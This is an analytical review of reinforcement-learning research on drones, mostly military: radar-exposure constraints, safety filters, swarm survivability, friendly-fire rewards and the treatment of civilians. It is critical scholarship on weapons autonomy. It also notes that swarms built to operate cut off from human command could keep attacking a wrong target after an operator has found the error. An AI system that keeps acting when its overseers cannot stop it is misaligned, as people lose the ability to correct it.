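| −10 | Avoids the hazard slightly |
| −15 | Avoids the hazard completely, but by a wide detour |
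| −50 | Avoids the hazard completely and fails to complete the task |

Ray and colleagues had warned that the software learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may fail to learn anything if it is too severe. They add that a designer cannot check in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. An officer cannot work out from a penalty of −15 how long the drone will be exposed, and the only way to find out is to train the drone and watch it fly.

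A constraint sets the permitted exposure directly, so the limit stays the same when other parts of the problem change. If the bonus for completing a task rose from 10 points to 20, a penalty of 10 would be half as large relative to the bonus, but a limit of three exposed steps would still apply.

The experiment is weaker evidence against penalties than it may seem. Yue and colleagues show the drone's path for each of the four values but report no success rates or average costs. They also tested no values between −10 and −15, where a satisfactory compromise might lie. Their result shows that behaviour is sensitive to the size of the penalty, but not that every fixed penalty fails, as every one does in the mathematical example from Ramirez and colleagues.

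In its standard form, the constraint made the drones alternate between obeying the limit and ignoring it. The multiplier kept rising while they were over the limit, stayed high for some time after they came back under it, and then fell to zero, at which point they ignored the limit again. The paper adds a damping term to stop this cycle, so its method still has settings that someone must choose, even though the threshold is easy to interpret.

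In the −15 result, the drone stayed out of the hazard altogether, which would be an excellent outcome if the goal were its survival. They consider this result too conservative because the detour reduced the task reward. They prefer the constrained policy because it completes the task and achieves a "trade-off between reward and safety", which here means accepting a little exposure in return for a better route.

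### Radar exposure in later papers

The group was working on attacks against air defences before it framed the problem as one of safety. In 2022 it published *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Cooperative Decision-Making for SEAD Mission* (Yue, Yang and colleagues), on the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD). *UAV Intelligent Mission Planning Based on SAC-Lagrangian Under Confrontation Conditions* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2024) followed the 2023 paper, again using a CMDP, and reports a task completion rate of 96 per cent. The scenario includes surface-to-air missiles, and the safety constraints cover radar threats and no-fly zones. A no-fly zone might keep drones away from a city, a neutral country or other friendly aircraft, and the constraint would look the same in each case. Even a zone over a city would restrict only where the drones fly and would place no limit on what their weapons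 hit.

When other researchers cite this work, they can leave out the military meaning of safety. *MSMAR-RL* (2025), a paper on high-speed pursuit between drones, cites the 2023 strike study alongside one on motion planning and describes the two as using barrier functions and constrained RL to ensure "collision avoidance and safe operation". The strike study has no cost for collisions, and the description doesn't mention radar. Someone who knew the study only from this citation could easily take it for general research on flight safety. The same passage criticises such work for its simple scenarios and lack of rigorous guarantees, but not for what its safety limits protect.

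In March 2026, Fu and Yang of Northwestern Polytechnical University, also in Xi'an, published *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, in which safety still means avoiding enemy detection. Their simulated drone is unarmed and has to reach an area for reconnaissance while five enemy drones patrol nearby, ready to attack if they detect it. It receives a penalty "to ensure flight safety" whenever it comes within an enemy's detection range, and a further penalty if it remains under attack for longer than a "safety threshold".

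Both penalties protect the drone, and the abstract describes the central conflict as one between mission efficiency and "survivability". The reward leaves out civilians, which matters less here than in a strike mission because the drone carries no weapons. But the penalty for exposure would work the same way if the drone were armed.

Exceeding the "safety threshold" only triggers a penalty, so it is not a cost threshold. Fu and Yang train three policies for different phases of the mission. The one for "safe cruise", before the drone has detected any enemies, ignores the threat penalty and takes the shortest route. In one flight they illustrate, the drone stays on course despite an enemy in its path because it can reach the target area before the enemy intercepts it.

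Over 50 test runs, the full system succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a standard RL algorithm. It averaged 0.24 exposures per run, or 12 in total, compared with 1.56 per run for the standard algorithm. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper elsewhere gives the same 0.24 as a time in seconds. It also reports success rates of 69 and 77 per cent for two conventional methods, although 50 runs each can only produce even percentages.

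In the 2023 strike simulation, the algorithm with the most radar exposure completed the most missions, because nothing in the simulation could shoot its drones down. In the 2026 simulation, where the enemy tries to intercept the drone, the system with the least exposure had the highest success rate. When the simulated enemy can end the mission, avoiding detection is largely part of completing it.

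## Safety filters and recovery policies in pursuit and navigation

Yue and colleagues applied their limit on radar exposure only during training, and nothing checked the drones' moves in flight. Safety filters and similar methods act on the policy's choices as the machine moves. Three of these methods are common in research on pursuit and navigation.

| Device | Input | Output | What the guarantee assumes |
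|---|---|---|---|
| Action mask, or shield | The current state | The actions the policy may choose from | The model correctly predicts the result of each action |
| Recovery policy | The current state and a forecast of danger | An action from either the ordinary policy or the recovery policy | The forecast comes early enough, and the recovery policy can still escape |
| Control barrier function | The current state and the proposed action | The closest action that obeys the rule | The model of motion is correct, and some action obeys every rule at once |

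These guarantees all mean that a machine that starts inside a permitted set of states will stay inside it, as long as the assumptions hold. Mathematicians call such a set forward invariant. Unlike a limit on an average, this kind of guarantee rules out even rare violations, but it covers only the quantities that define the set.

### An action mask for hypersonic flight

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) uses a flight envelope, the range of conditions an aircraft can withstand, as its permitted set. The software controls the climb, descent and speed of a simulated hypersonic vehicle. At each step it has 20 possible actions, each combining one of five angles of attack (the tilt of the vehicle against the oncoming air) with one of four throttle settings. The mask removes actions that would take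 the vehicle out of the envelope.

A program computes the mask before training. It divides the possible states into roughly 10,000 cells, tests every action in each cell, and rules out those that would break a physical limit at the next step. A vehicle can be within its limits but unable to avoid breaking them, like a car travelling at full speed a metre from a wall. The program therefore also removes every cell from which all actions lead to a violation or to a removed cell, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. Each remaining cell then has at least one action that leads to another remaining cell.

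The hard limits cover air pressure, structural load, heating and speed, which must stay between Mach 4 and Mach 15. In the model, the engine produces no thrust below Mach 4, and falling below that speed counts as a physical failure, so a vehicle slowing down to land would be unsafe by this definition. A looser "safety box" surrounds the cruising altitude of 35 kilometres and speed of 2,500 metres per second. The vehicle may leave the box but loses reward while outside it.

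All of these limits protect the vehicle. The state includes only altitude, speed, flight angle and mass, not position over the ground, so the software cannot distinguish flight over an ocean from flight over a city. That is reasonable for a flight controller, and a vehicle that stays intact is less likely to fall on anyone. But the same mask would also keep a missile intact on its way to a target. Rastgoftar mentions weapons only when reviewing earlier research, including the hypersonic strike study by Gaudet and colleagues.

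The abstract says that unsafe behaviours are "never intentionally selected", which does not rule out selecting them unintentionally. The program tests each cell at one representative state, and a vehicle elsewhere in the same cell may respond differently. The simulated vehicle also moves exactly as the equations predict, and the paper leaves uncertainty to future work. The training procedure has a rule for restarting the vehicle after it breaks a hard limit, which would be unnecessary if the mask could never fail. The paper illustrates the result with a plot of one simulated flight, which starts outside the safety box, returns to it and breaks no hard limit.

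Rastgoftar also co-authored a civilian paper that takes the idea further, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes: Reinforcement Learning without Safety Concerns* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026). Its policy chooses from a list of ready-made controllers for a small quadcopter instead of issuing its own commands. The team certifies each controller as stable beforehand, so there are no unsafe actions left to mask.

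"Safe" here means the quadcopter stays close to its planned motion as it settles into a hover. The model has no obstacles, so every policy that is safe in this sense would follow the plan even if it led through a crowd.

The proof also has a gap. The theorem treats each controller separately, with its own measure of error, but the policy switches between them. Switching between controllers that are each stable can still make a machine unstable, so a guarantee for every possible sequence of switches requires a single measure that works for all the controllers.

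### A recovery policy for drone combat

*MSMAR-RL*, the pursuit paper that cites Yue and colleagues' strike study, appeared in 2025 at IJCAI, a major AI conference. It makes the boldest safety claim of the pursuit papers, a guarantee of "zero-constraint-violation" in high-speed combat between drones. One simulated drone chases another among obstacles, including cylinders that represent buildings. The paper describes the aim of such games as getting the enemy drone within firing range without being targeted.

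The system has two policies. The pursuit policy earns reward for getting close to the opponent and pointing towards it. The recovery policy, an idea from civilian robotics, learns only to get away from obstacles. A safety discriminator estimates how dangerous the situation will be several steps later if the drone carries on as it is. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the recovery policy takes over. The warning has to come several steps ahead because a fast aircraft can't turn quickly enough to avoid an obstacle at the last moment.

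The paper defines failure as a set of states that typically includes hitting an obstacle or leaving the mission area. But the function used in training measures only the distance to an obstacle and treats anything under 1,000 metres as failure, so the claimed guarantee covers less than the definition suggests. Flying too high or too low brings only a penalty in the pursuit reward.

The drone is supposed to stay 1,000 metres away from a building, and it completes its task by coming within 300 metres of its opponent, another drone. The danger estimate is based on a value that combines both distances by taking the larger of two numbers. One falls to zero or below when the drone gets within 300 metres of its opponent, and the other should rise above zero if the drone ever enters the failure set. The value is favourable only if the drone reaches its opponent without a violation. The safety measure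 therefore partly reflects mission success, since a drone in open sky with no hope of catching its opponent would get an unfavourable value even though it was in no danger.

The printed training function also doesn't match the theory. In the theory, a state is a failure if the function is greater than zero. The training function is zero at a safe distance and negative closer in, so taken literally, even a crash would count as safe. This may be only a sign error, since the same function also trains the recovery policy, where a negative score for danger makes sense. Still, the proof doesn't automatically apply to a program that uses a different function.

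Even with the sign corrected, the proof applies to policies that always respond to a given state in the same way, and it depends on an accurate measure of danger. The discriminator is a neural network that learns to approximate that measure from examples, so it can be wrong. The researchers trained the recovery policy until it reached "a low constraint violation", a weaker standard than zero violation.

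The test results show the difference:

| Method | Games in which the drone caught its opponent | Steps without a violation | Time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSMAR-RL | 61.91% | 99.02% | 87 seconds |
| Pursuit policy alone | 61.91% | 86.33% | 49 seconds |
| Fixed penalty for danger | 0% | 100% | Never succeeded |
| Lagrange multiplier | 47.62% | 97.85% | 124 seconds |

The recovery policy made the drone much safer without reducing the number of catches, though each catch took longer. Still, only 80.95 per cent of games were free of violations. Because a game has many steps, nearly one game in five can include a violation even when 99 per cent of steps are safe. Only the fixed penalty method had no violations, but its drone never caught its opponent. Yue and colleagues' drone similarly failed its task under their largest penalty.

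*MSMAR-RL* probably used a small test, since every percentage it reports for whole games matches a whole number of games out of 21. If there were 21 games, the drone caught its opponent in 13 and avoided violations in 17. Without the attention mechanism, which weighs how urgent each obstacle is, it avoided violations in 18. Without the look-ahead over several steps, it avoided them in only 8. This is good evidence that early warning from the look-ahead helps, but the full system's violations in 4 of the 21 games are evidence against a claim of zero violations.

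Some of these violations may have been close passes rather than crashes. The paper describes unsafe steps as collisions with obstacles, but its training function treats coming within 1,000 metres of one as a failure.

The paper's ethics statement limits the work to civilian uses, such as intercepting unauthorised drones in no-fly zones, although the rest of the paper describes combat. In either use, the constraint protects the pursuing drone and whatever it might fly into, including buildings and the people inside them. But success in the simulation means locking on to the opponent, and the model, like Palmas's, leaves out stray shots and falling wreckage.

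### When the obstacle is a person

Civilian navigation research uses almost the same constraint. In *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to fly through a simulated forest. The intended uses are inspection, environmental monitoring and rescue. Instead of adding a filter, they cap an average cost with a Lagrange multiplier. The cost counts every collision and, within a chosen distance of the nearest object, also rises as the drone gets closer.

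The forest consists of 100, 200 or 300 cylinders in an area 40 metres square. The full system reached its destination without a collision in 96.9, 95.3 and 94.5 per cent of flights respectively. In the densest forest, adding the safety constraint to an otherwise identical system raised the success rate from 66.4 to 86.7 per cent, and training on easier forests first raised it to 94.5 per cent. Because a collision ends the flight, making the drone safer also makes it more likely to succeed, as in Fu and Yang's reconnaissance mission.

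Zhang and colleagues' paper differs from the combat paper in how an object comes to count as an obstacle. Their drone carries a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to anything within four metres, and the cost depends on the distance to the nearest surface, whatever it belongs to. The rule therefore covers bystanders by default. The simulation contains no people, but a person in the drone's path would reflect the laser much as a tree does, so coming too close would incur a cost. However, the scanner has only four rows of beams, so it might miss a raised arm, and a running child is harder to avoid than a cylinder.

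In *MSMAR-RL*, the recovery policy instead receives a list of obstacles. A person would count as an obstacle only if another part of the system added them to the list, so the avoidance rule might work perfectly and still fail to protect someone who was not listed.

An obstacle rule also limits only collisions with the drone itself. Like a no-fly zone, it does not limit what an armed drone's weapons hit. A constraint that did would have to depend on the distance between people and the point of impact, which none of these papers represents.

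### A separation rule that depends on the assigned role

A model can also include a person or vehicle with its avoidance rule switched off. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) simulates four drones defending an area against intruders. The system doesn't use RL. A large language model gives each defending drone a role every few seconds, and a conventional controller works out how the drone should move. A filter built from control barrier functions then corrects any command that would bring the drone too close to another.

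The barrier function combines the distance between two drones with the speed at which they approach each other:

> v + √(a × (distance − minimum distance)) ≥ 0

Here v is the rate at which the distance between the drones is growing, which is negative when they are approaching each other, and a is a constant that reflects how hard they can brake. The formula limits how fast the drones may approach each other, and the limit falls as they get closer. Suppose a is 4 metres per second squared and the minimum distance is 10 metres. The limit is 10 metres per second when the drones are 35 metres apart, 4 metres per second at 14 metres, and zero at 10 metres. If the proposed command respects the limit, the filter doesn't change it. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest command that does.

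The guarantee depends on the drones starting far enough apart, knowing each other's position and speed, and responding as the model predicts. It also requires a command that satisfies every rule at once, which may not exist in a crowded space. Acharya and colleagues therefore let the filter break a rule and penalize it heavily for doing so. This keeps the program running but turns the hard limit back into a penalty. Their simulation ends a run if two defenders collide, although a strict separation rule would prevent such a collision.

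Barrier functions, like cost functions, can limit almost anything. In a pursuit, one might prevent collisions, another might keep commands within the motors' limits, and a third might keep the target within sensor range. Researchers can call all three "safety constraints", but the third keeps the pursuit going, and would work against a person trying to get away if that person were the target.

Acharya and colleagues use the same controller to move drones toward an intruder in the "capture" and "neutralize" roles, but apply different separation rules. In the capture role, the filter keeps each drone a minimum distance from the intruder, and at least two drones have to close in together. In the neutralize role, the researchers remove the minimum distance so that a single drone can hit the intruder, which also puts the drone out of action. The defending drones must keep apart from each other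 in both roles.

The filter works correctly in both cases because it enforces whichever rules the assigned role leaves active. Its guarantee therefore doesn't mean that an attack is safe for the target or anyone nearby. Their safety depends on who assigns the role and which rules the role can remove.

Even in the capture role, the separation rule protects the defending drones, not the intruder. The planner may give up that protection when it rates stopping an intruder above keeping a drone. The paper recommends capture because it preserves the defending drones and can yield intelligence from the captured one. Capture also scores two points, while neutralizing scores one.

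A second experiment adds the risk of choosing the wrong target. Each approaching object has a 70 per cent chance of being a hostile drone, a 15 per cent chance of being a bird and a 15 per cent chance of being a civilian drone, though every game includes at least one hostile drone. The language model receives a picture of each object the defenders detect. The three models tested almost never sent a drone after a bird, but they often confused civilian drones with hostile ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned defenders to engage civilian drones 134 times in 80 games, the most of the three.

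The filter could not correct such a mistake because it acts on the role and does not use the picture. If the role was capture, the separation rule would still keep the defenders from hitting the civilian drone, but if the role was neutralize, the rule would be off, as it would be for a hostile drone. According to the model's written instructions, engaging a harmless object wastes a defender's time while real threats go unaddressed, but the scoring system does not deduct points for damaging one.

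A designer could add rules that no role can remove, such as a minimum distance from anything identified as civilian. The designer could also require a person to confirm the target before the system lifts the separation rule. The filter could enforce the civilian distance as easily as it keeps friendly drones apart, but only for objects the system had correctly identified.

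## Swarms: collisions, friendly fire and expendable drones

Yue and colleagues limited the radar exposure of each of their three drones because losing any one could end the mission. In a larger swarm of interchangeable drones, the others can take over a lost drone's work, so that reason for protecting each drone largely disappears. The designer then has to decide whether "safe" describes each drone or the swarm as a whole.

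### A drone's survival and a swarm's survival

Suppose ten drones set out to map an area, and any six can finish the job. Each has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others. All ten survive about 11 per cent of the time, but at least six survive about 97 per cent of the time. The plan would therefore break a rule that limited the chance of losing any drone to 5 per cent, but would meet one that set the same limit on the chance of ending up with fewer than six.

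One measure can also improve while the other gets worse. If the operator switched to 20 cheaper drones, each with a 60 per cent chance of surviving, at least six would survive 99.8 per cent of the time, but average losses would rise from two drones to eight.

A CMDP would more naturally cap the average number of drones lost. With ten drones and a cap of one, the cap allows both a plan that gives each drone a 10 per cent chance of loss and a plan that sacrifices the same drone every time. The owner of ten identical drones may not mind which plan is used, but the choice would matter a great deal if one of the aircraft had a crew.

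Chinese industry uses "survivability" to describe the swarm as a whole. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports on an article from a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned company that builds drone swarms. The institute names survivability as one of five capabilities that make a swarm effective in battle, and describes it as the ability to recover from combat losses, broken radio links and electromagnetic interference. A swarm therefore survives if it can carry on without the drones it has lost. Because the article comes from a manufacturer, it is weak evidence of how well such swarms work.

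CETC claims this ability mainly for swarms of identical drones and calls resilience in mixed swarms an ongoing challenge. That fits the strike mission in Yue and colleagues' study, where the decoy, spotter and shooter had different jobs.

Separation rules limit how close the drones come to each other, and rules against friendly fire limit where they shoot. Drones that keep their distance can still shoot each other down. Both kinds of protection differ from the survival of the group, though they are easy to confuse with it, because a large swarm can complete its mission even after collisions and friendly fire.

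### Collision rules in a jammed swarm

Lourenço and Grilo (2025), in *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, tested how separation rules affect communication within a swarm. Four simulated drones fly towards a target area while a jammer interferes with their radios. The performance score combines the average capacity of the radio links with the capacity of the weakest link. It does not measure the success of an attack or a search.

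The researchers compared an RL policy with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its best solutions. They applied three collision rules. The first allows all collisions. The second requires the drones to be apart at the end of each 13.4-second stage but lets them overlap during it. The third requires them to stay apart throughout.

| Collision rule | RL score | Average link capacity under RL (bits per second) | Genetic algorithm's score |
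|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions allowed | 2.70 × 10¹⁵ | 21,200,000 | 3.29 × 10⁸ |
| Apart at the end of each stage | 1.13 × 10⁷ | 5,300 | 2.25 × 10⁸ |
| Apart throughout | 7.05 × 10⁶ | 4,890 | 1.76 × 10⁷ |

The RL policy had no collisions under the second rule or the third, which was the strictest. Its score fell with each, but nearly all of the fall came with the second rule, when average link capacity dropped by a factor of 4,000. Capacity dropped by only another 8 per cent under the third.

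The likely reason is that drones allowed to collide can occupy almost the same position. In the study's radio model, a signal is about 3,000 times weaker at 20 metres, the minimum separation, than at one metre. A real swarm could not fly that close together, so the first row is a poor baseline for measuring how much safety lowers performance. The change from the second rule to the third is more informative, and it lowered the RL score by 38 per cent.

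Even that comparison is a little unclear. Lourenço and Grilo write that the drones avoid collisions by flying at different altitudes, which would make crossing paths harmless, but their two-dimensional model has no altitude.

The loss in score also depends on the algorithm. The genetic algorithm lost about a third of its score under the second rule and then 92 per cent of what remained under the third. Lourenço and Grilo write that RL reached roughly 30 per cent of the genetic algorithm's score under the second rule, but in their results the share is 5 per cent. The 30 per cent matches the capacity of the weakest link.

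They also trained three models to imitate the genetic algorithm's solutions, and reported collision rates for two of them. Under the strictest rule, the examples contained no collisions, yet one of the two models produced collisions in about 25 per cent of cases and the other in about 95 per cent. A small error in copying a safe position can put two drones in the same place. Military software that learns from recorded decisions, such as the fire-support system of Lee and colleagues, carries the same risk, even if every recorded decision was harmless.

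### Safety above formation

A designer can also build a ranking into the reward. Huang, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *A Learning Framework For Cooperative Collision Avoidance of UAV Swarms*, state that safety should take priority over cooperation and formation. They treat obstacles as hills on a map and train the drones to fly along the contour lines, which never cross each other or pass over a summit. The reward for each drone is:

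> contour term + (formation × collision)

The contour term favours smooth paths at a safe distance from obstacles. The formation value is the cosine of the angle between the drone's current direction and its planned one, so it is 1 when the drone is on course and 0.5 when it has swerved by 60 degrees. The collision value is 0 if the drone comes too close to an obstacle and 1 otherwise.

Because the formation reward is multiplied by the collision term, a drone earns nothing for perfect formation at the moment of a collision. If the designer had subtracted a fixed penalty instead, a large enough formation reward could have outweighed it, much as the reward for kills outweighed the penalty for dead soldiers in Corbett's infantry prototype.

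The ranking can still fail when the formation value is negative. A drone that has to turn 120 degrees away from its planned course to avoid an obstacle has a formation value of −0.5, whereas a collision would raise the product to zero. A trained policy may never exploit this, because the contour term still discourages flying close to obstacles. Huang and colleagues describe the minimum distance as a "hard constraint", but the product only changes the reward, so it works as a penalty.

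They handle the distance between drones separately. During training, another optimiser moves the drones until their contour lines are far enough apart. It doesn't run in flight, so the finished policy has to keep the spacing it learned. The safety filter that Acharya and colleagues use, by contrast, checks each command during flight. *Hierarchical Graph-Attention Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University, also addresses separation, in mixed drone swarms for inspection and search and rescue.

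Putting safety above formation sets the priority only between those two goals. If someone armed the same swarm and added a large reward for destroying a target, collision avoidance could still rank above formation but well below the attack.

### Friendly fire and the value of a draw

The clearest test of a friendly-fire penalty involves fighter jets rather than drones. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj and colleagues, from the Swiss AI institute IDSIA and the research arm of Switzerland's defence procurement agency, trained simulated aircraft based on the Dassault Rafale. In the abstract, they call the simulation "safe-to-fail", meaning that failures in it hurt nobody.

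All the jets fly at the same altitude, but they can pass through one another unharmed. The simulator removes an aircraft only when a cannon or rocket hits it or when it reaches the edge of the map. A cannon may destroy anything in a cone in front of the aircraft, including a partner. The study penalises friendly fire but has no separation rule, the reverse of the jamming study.

| Event | Effect on the aircraft's reward |
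|---|---|
| It destroys an opponent | +1 to +2 |
| An opponent destroys it | −2 |
| It destroys a friendly aircraft | −2 |
| It leaves the map | −5 |

An aircraft that shoots down two opponents and its own partner finishes between 0 and 2 points ahead. The penalty for flying off the map is more than twice the penalty for shooting down the partner. The authors explain that aircraft may leave the map less often, so the penalty has to be larger to influence training. Readers therefore can't treat the penalties as a ranking of how bad each event is.

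In the printed formula, the reward for a kill also rises with the share of ammunition the aircraft has already used, although the paper describes this part as encouraging efficiency. If the software used that formula, it favoured heavier firing, which would probably not make a nearby partner safer.

Under this reward, a jet loses no points when its partner shoots it down, because the penalty for being destroyed applies only to enemy fire. Selmonaj and colleagues tested a version that also deducts 2 points from the victim, which gives each jet a reason to stay out of its partner's line of fire. They evaluated both versions over 1,000 two-against-two battles with scripted opponents.

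Friendly fire became less frequent with the extra penalty. So did every other event the authors counted, including kills and losses to the enemy, though the reductions were slight. Draws increased notably. The authors concluded that "accepting the risk of friendly fire can still enhance combat performance" and kept the original reward.

That conclusion depends on treating a draw as a poor result. A battle counts as a draw if each side has at least one aircraft left when time runs out. The more cautious jets won less often, but fewer of them were shot down, whether by opponents or by each other. Someone whose priority was bringing the aircraft home might have chosen the rejected version. The real Rafale carries a crew, so friendly losses like these would normally include people.

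The evidence for a general trade-off is weak. The event counts appear only in a bar chart, so a reader can't work out exactly how many extra draws there were for each aircraft saved, and the researchers tried only one stronger penalty. They also set no limit on friendly fire, so the accepted rate is whatever rate the −2 penalty produced.

In a further test, each aircraft received its own reward plus half of its partner's, including half of any penalty for being shot down. This version performed worst of the three. The more agile type of aircraft earned more reward than before and the other type earned less. The authors suspect that some aircraft became "lazy", collecting reward for their partner's work. They don't report whether partners survived more often. The result counts against the simple idea that a shared score will make members of a group protect each other.

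A higher-level "commander" policy assigns each aircraft to attack a particular opponent or to escape. Aircraft assigned to escape use a policy that is the only part of the system trained mainly to survive, with no reward for kills. In the most successful version, the commander chose escape about 13 per cent of the time.

The researchers train the lower-level policies first and then freeze them, so the jets keep whatever caution they have learned. But the commander's own reward omits the penalty for friendly fire, so the commander isn't specifically penalized when its choice of targets sends one aircraft into another's line of fire.

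### HG-STR and the "100% kill rate"

A swarm study widely covered in the press in 2026 reports success but does not define it in its abstract. *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents HG-STR, a system for drones that search several areas and attack the targets they find. The researchers work at Northwestern Polytechnical University and Xidian University in Xi'an, and the Chinese aeronautics journal *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica* put the paper online in May.

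Each drone builds a network of links between the drones, targets and search areas it has information on. It also stores earlier observations, which helps when it loses sight of something. A "policy network" then assigns targets and decides how many resources to commit to each.

The abstract doesn't name the training method. The method may be RL, since "policy network" is a common RL term and the reference list includes several surveys of multi-agent RL, but a policy network can also learn by copying another algorithm's decisions. The abstract mentions no reward, cost function or constraint, so it doesn't show whether training penalised the loss of a drone.

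It reports three results from simulation:

- The task completion rate was 37.14 per cent higher than with conventional rule-based algorithms.
- Each decision took milliseconds, compared with seconds for an algorithm that optimises the whole plan at once.
- The task success rate was 94 per cent when the drones could communicate only over a very short range.

The abstract doesn't define "completion" or "success", or establish that they are the same measure. The 37.14 per cent could be a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. For example, a rise from 70 to 96 per cent would be a relative gain of 37.14 per cent.

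Press reports gave a higher figure, which isn't in the abstract. The trade publication DroneXL wrote that the researchers claimed a "100% kill rate" in simulation. IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* describes a test in which ten drones found and destroyed all their assigned targets in an area 100 kilometres square. Both figures may be right, since the swarm could have achieved 100 per cent in that test and 94 per cent with very limited communication.

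That account suggests that "kill rate" means the share of assigned targets destroyed. If so, a swarm that destroyed all its assigned targets would score 100 per cent even if it lost nine of its ten drones or also hit things that were not on its list.

DroneXL is rightly sceptical, noting that a perfect score in a simulator partly reflects the simulator. It lists civilians alongside bad weather, deception and damaged sensors as things that worsen real performance. That treats bystanders as a source of error in the attack, which is a different concern from protecting them. Its description of the system also needs some caution, because it includes radar sites, forests and ridgelines in the network, while the abstract lists only drones, targets and search areas.

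Neither the Chinese nor the English abstract mentions safety. The nearest concept in HG-STR is resilience, which protects the mission by letting drones continue when communication fails. According to IBTimes UK, each drone's entry in the network holds its position, speed, remaining ammunition and previous assignments. To a drone with a short radio range, a partner that the enemy has shot down may look much like one that has flown out of contact, and in either case the drone has to carry on with those it can still reach.

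This resilience can make a mistake harder to stop. Many civilian drones land or fly home when they lose their radio link, but IBTimes UK reports that the researchers expect the technology to support swarms that enter areas completely cut off from human command. An operator who discovered that a target was wrong might then be unable to call off the attack.

### What makes a drone expendable

Chinese military writing gives reasons for accepting the loss of drones. Ditter (2025), in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, reviewed work by Chinese military and defence-industry experts for the US research organisation CNA. The experts see four advantages in uncrewed systems:

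- Fewer soldiers have to take part in the most dangerous operations, so casualties fall.
- Small and medium drones are cheaper to produce.
- Operators are easier to train.
- Weaker armed forces gain a way to compete with stronger ones.

The first two points on this list are the usual reasons for treating drones as expendable, though the list doesn't call them that. Sending a drone protects the soldier who would otherwise have gone, and a low price makes the drone easier to replace. Using many drones also makes each one more expendable. Ditter reports that in 2021 CETC tested a launcher for up to 200 fixed-wing drones. With that many, losing any one of them may hardly affect the mission.

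The sources are articles from military and technical journals and party-controlled media. They show which arguments Chinese experts make in public, but not how many drones a commander would be willing to lose.

Soldiers gain this protection before the swarm's software makes any decision, as they do in Nam and Hyung's argument for uncrewed tanks. Soldiers who stay behind don't appear in the simulation, so it doesn't need a cost function to protect them. The reward determines how freely the software may sacrifice the machines.

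The commander policy of Selmonaj and colleagues gains one point for each enemy aircraft destroyed and loses one for each of its own, so a one-for-one trade nets zero. Corbett's infantry prototype uses nearly the same exchange rate for soldiers. The aircraft are of a crewed type and the soldiers are human, but these rates would seem just as natural in a model of cheap drones. A designer who copied either reward into a swarm model, or a swarm's reward into a model with people in it, would have to change the numbers by hand to reflect the difference between losing a person and losing a drone.

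Accepting the loss of drones could also protect people outside the swarm. A crew under threat may fire at something it hasn't identified, while a drone can wait or move closer, at the risk of being shot down. But a policy would learn this restraint only if its training penalised attacking the wrong target more heavily than losing a drone or missing a chance to attack.

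## Where civilians appear in the models

A penalty for attacking the wrong target needs a rule about which targets are wrong. For civilians, the law of armed conflict supplies one. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, selects three of its duties as a basis for testing military AI:

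- Distinction (Articles 48 and 52): attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must aim only at combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage.
- Proportionality (Article 51): an attack is unlawful if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
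- Precaution (Article 57): planners must take all feasible steps, in their choice of weapons and methods, to avoid that harm or at least minimize it.

These rules permit some attacks that kill civilians. Proportionality requires an attacker to weigh the expected civilian harm of each attack against its expected military advantage. Even when an attack is proportionate, the attacker must take precautions.

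Drinkall cites the lawyer Marco Sassòli's point that this law binds only human beings. A commander who acts on a program's recommendation can therefore break the treaty, but the program itself can't.

### Absent, forbidden, penalized or capped

A model can treat civilians in four ways, and none of them covers all three duties:

| Treatment | What it can express | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|
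| Absent | Nothing about civilians | Any of the three duties |
| Forbidden target | Never aim at this person or place | Harm to people near a permitted target |
| Penalty | Fewer civilian deaths are better | A level of harm that no gain can outweigh |
| Capped cost | Harm must stay within a limit | A reason to reduce harm further once it is within the limit |

Civilians do not appear in most of the strike and allocation papers or in AGAMOTTO, Corbett's prototype for planning infantry attacks. Its simulated village has three-dimensional buildings but no residents, and none of the software's observations, actions or rewards involve civilians. Corbett judges the trained squads on reward, training time, enemy deaths and friendly losses, so the evaluation could not reveal harm to civilians.

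A later version might indirectly take some account of civilians. Corbett proposes to start training from the squad leader's existing plan, though this is untested. If the leader had routed the squad around a house with a family inside, software that only imitated the plan would tend to keep the detour. But one of the two methods Corbett is considering also uses the mission reward to improve on the plan. That reward includes a small penalty for each step away from the enemy but none for endangering civilians, so the software might learn to drop the detour.

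A list of forbidden targets comes closest to representing the duty of distinction. It suits places whose status rarely changes, such as hospitals, but a person's status can change within minutes. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that civilians lose their protection from direct attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A fixed list can't represent this change, so the model would need to track what people are doing.

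The prohibition also depends on detecting the people it covers. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes an imaginary autonomous weapon that may act only if it can positively distinguish targets from non-targets. The scenario assumes that the weapon detects 92 per cent of non-combatants, so it has an 8 per cent chance of missing a lone bystander. If each detection were independent, it would miss all four members of a family only about 4 times in 100,000. But if the family is indoors, the same roof hides all four, and the chance of missing them all could be far higher.

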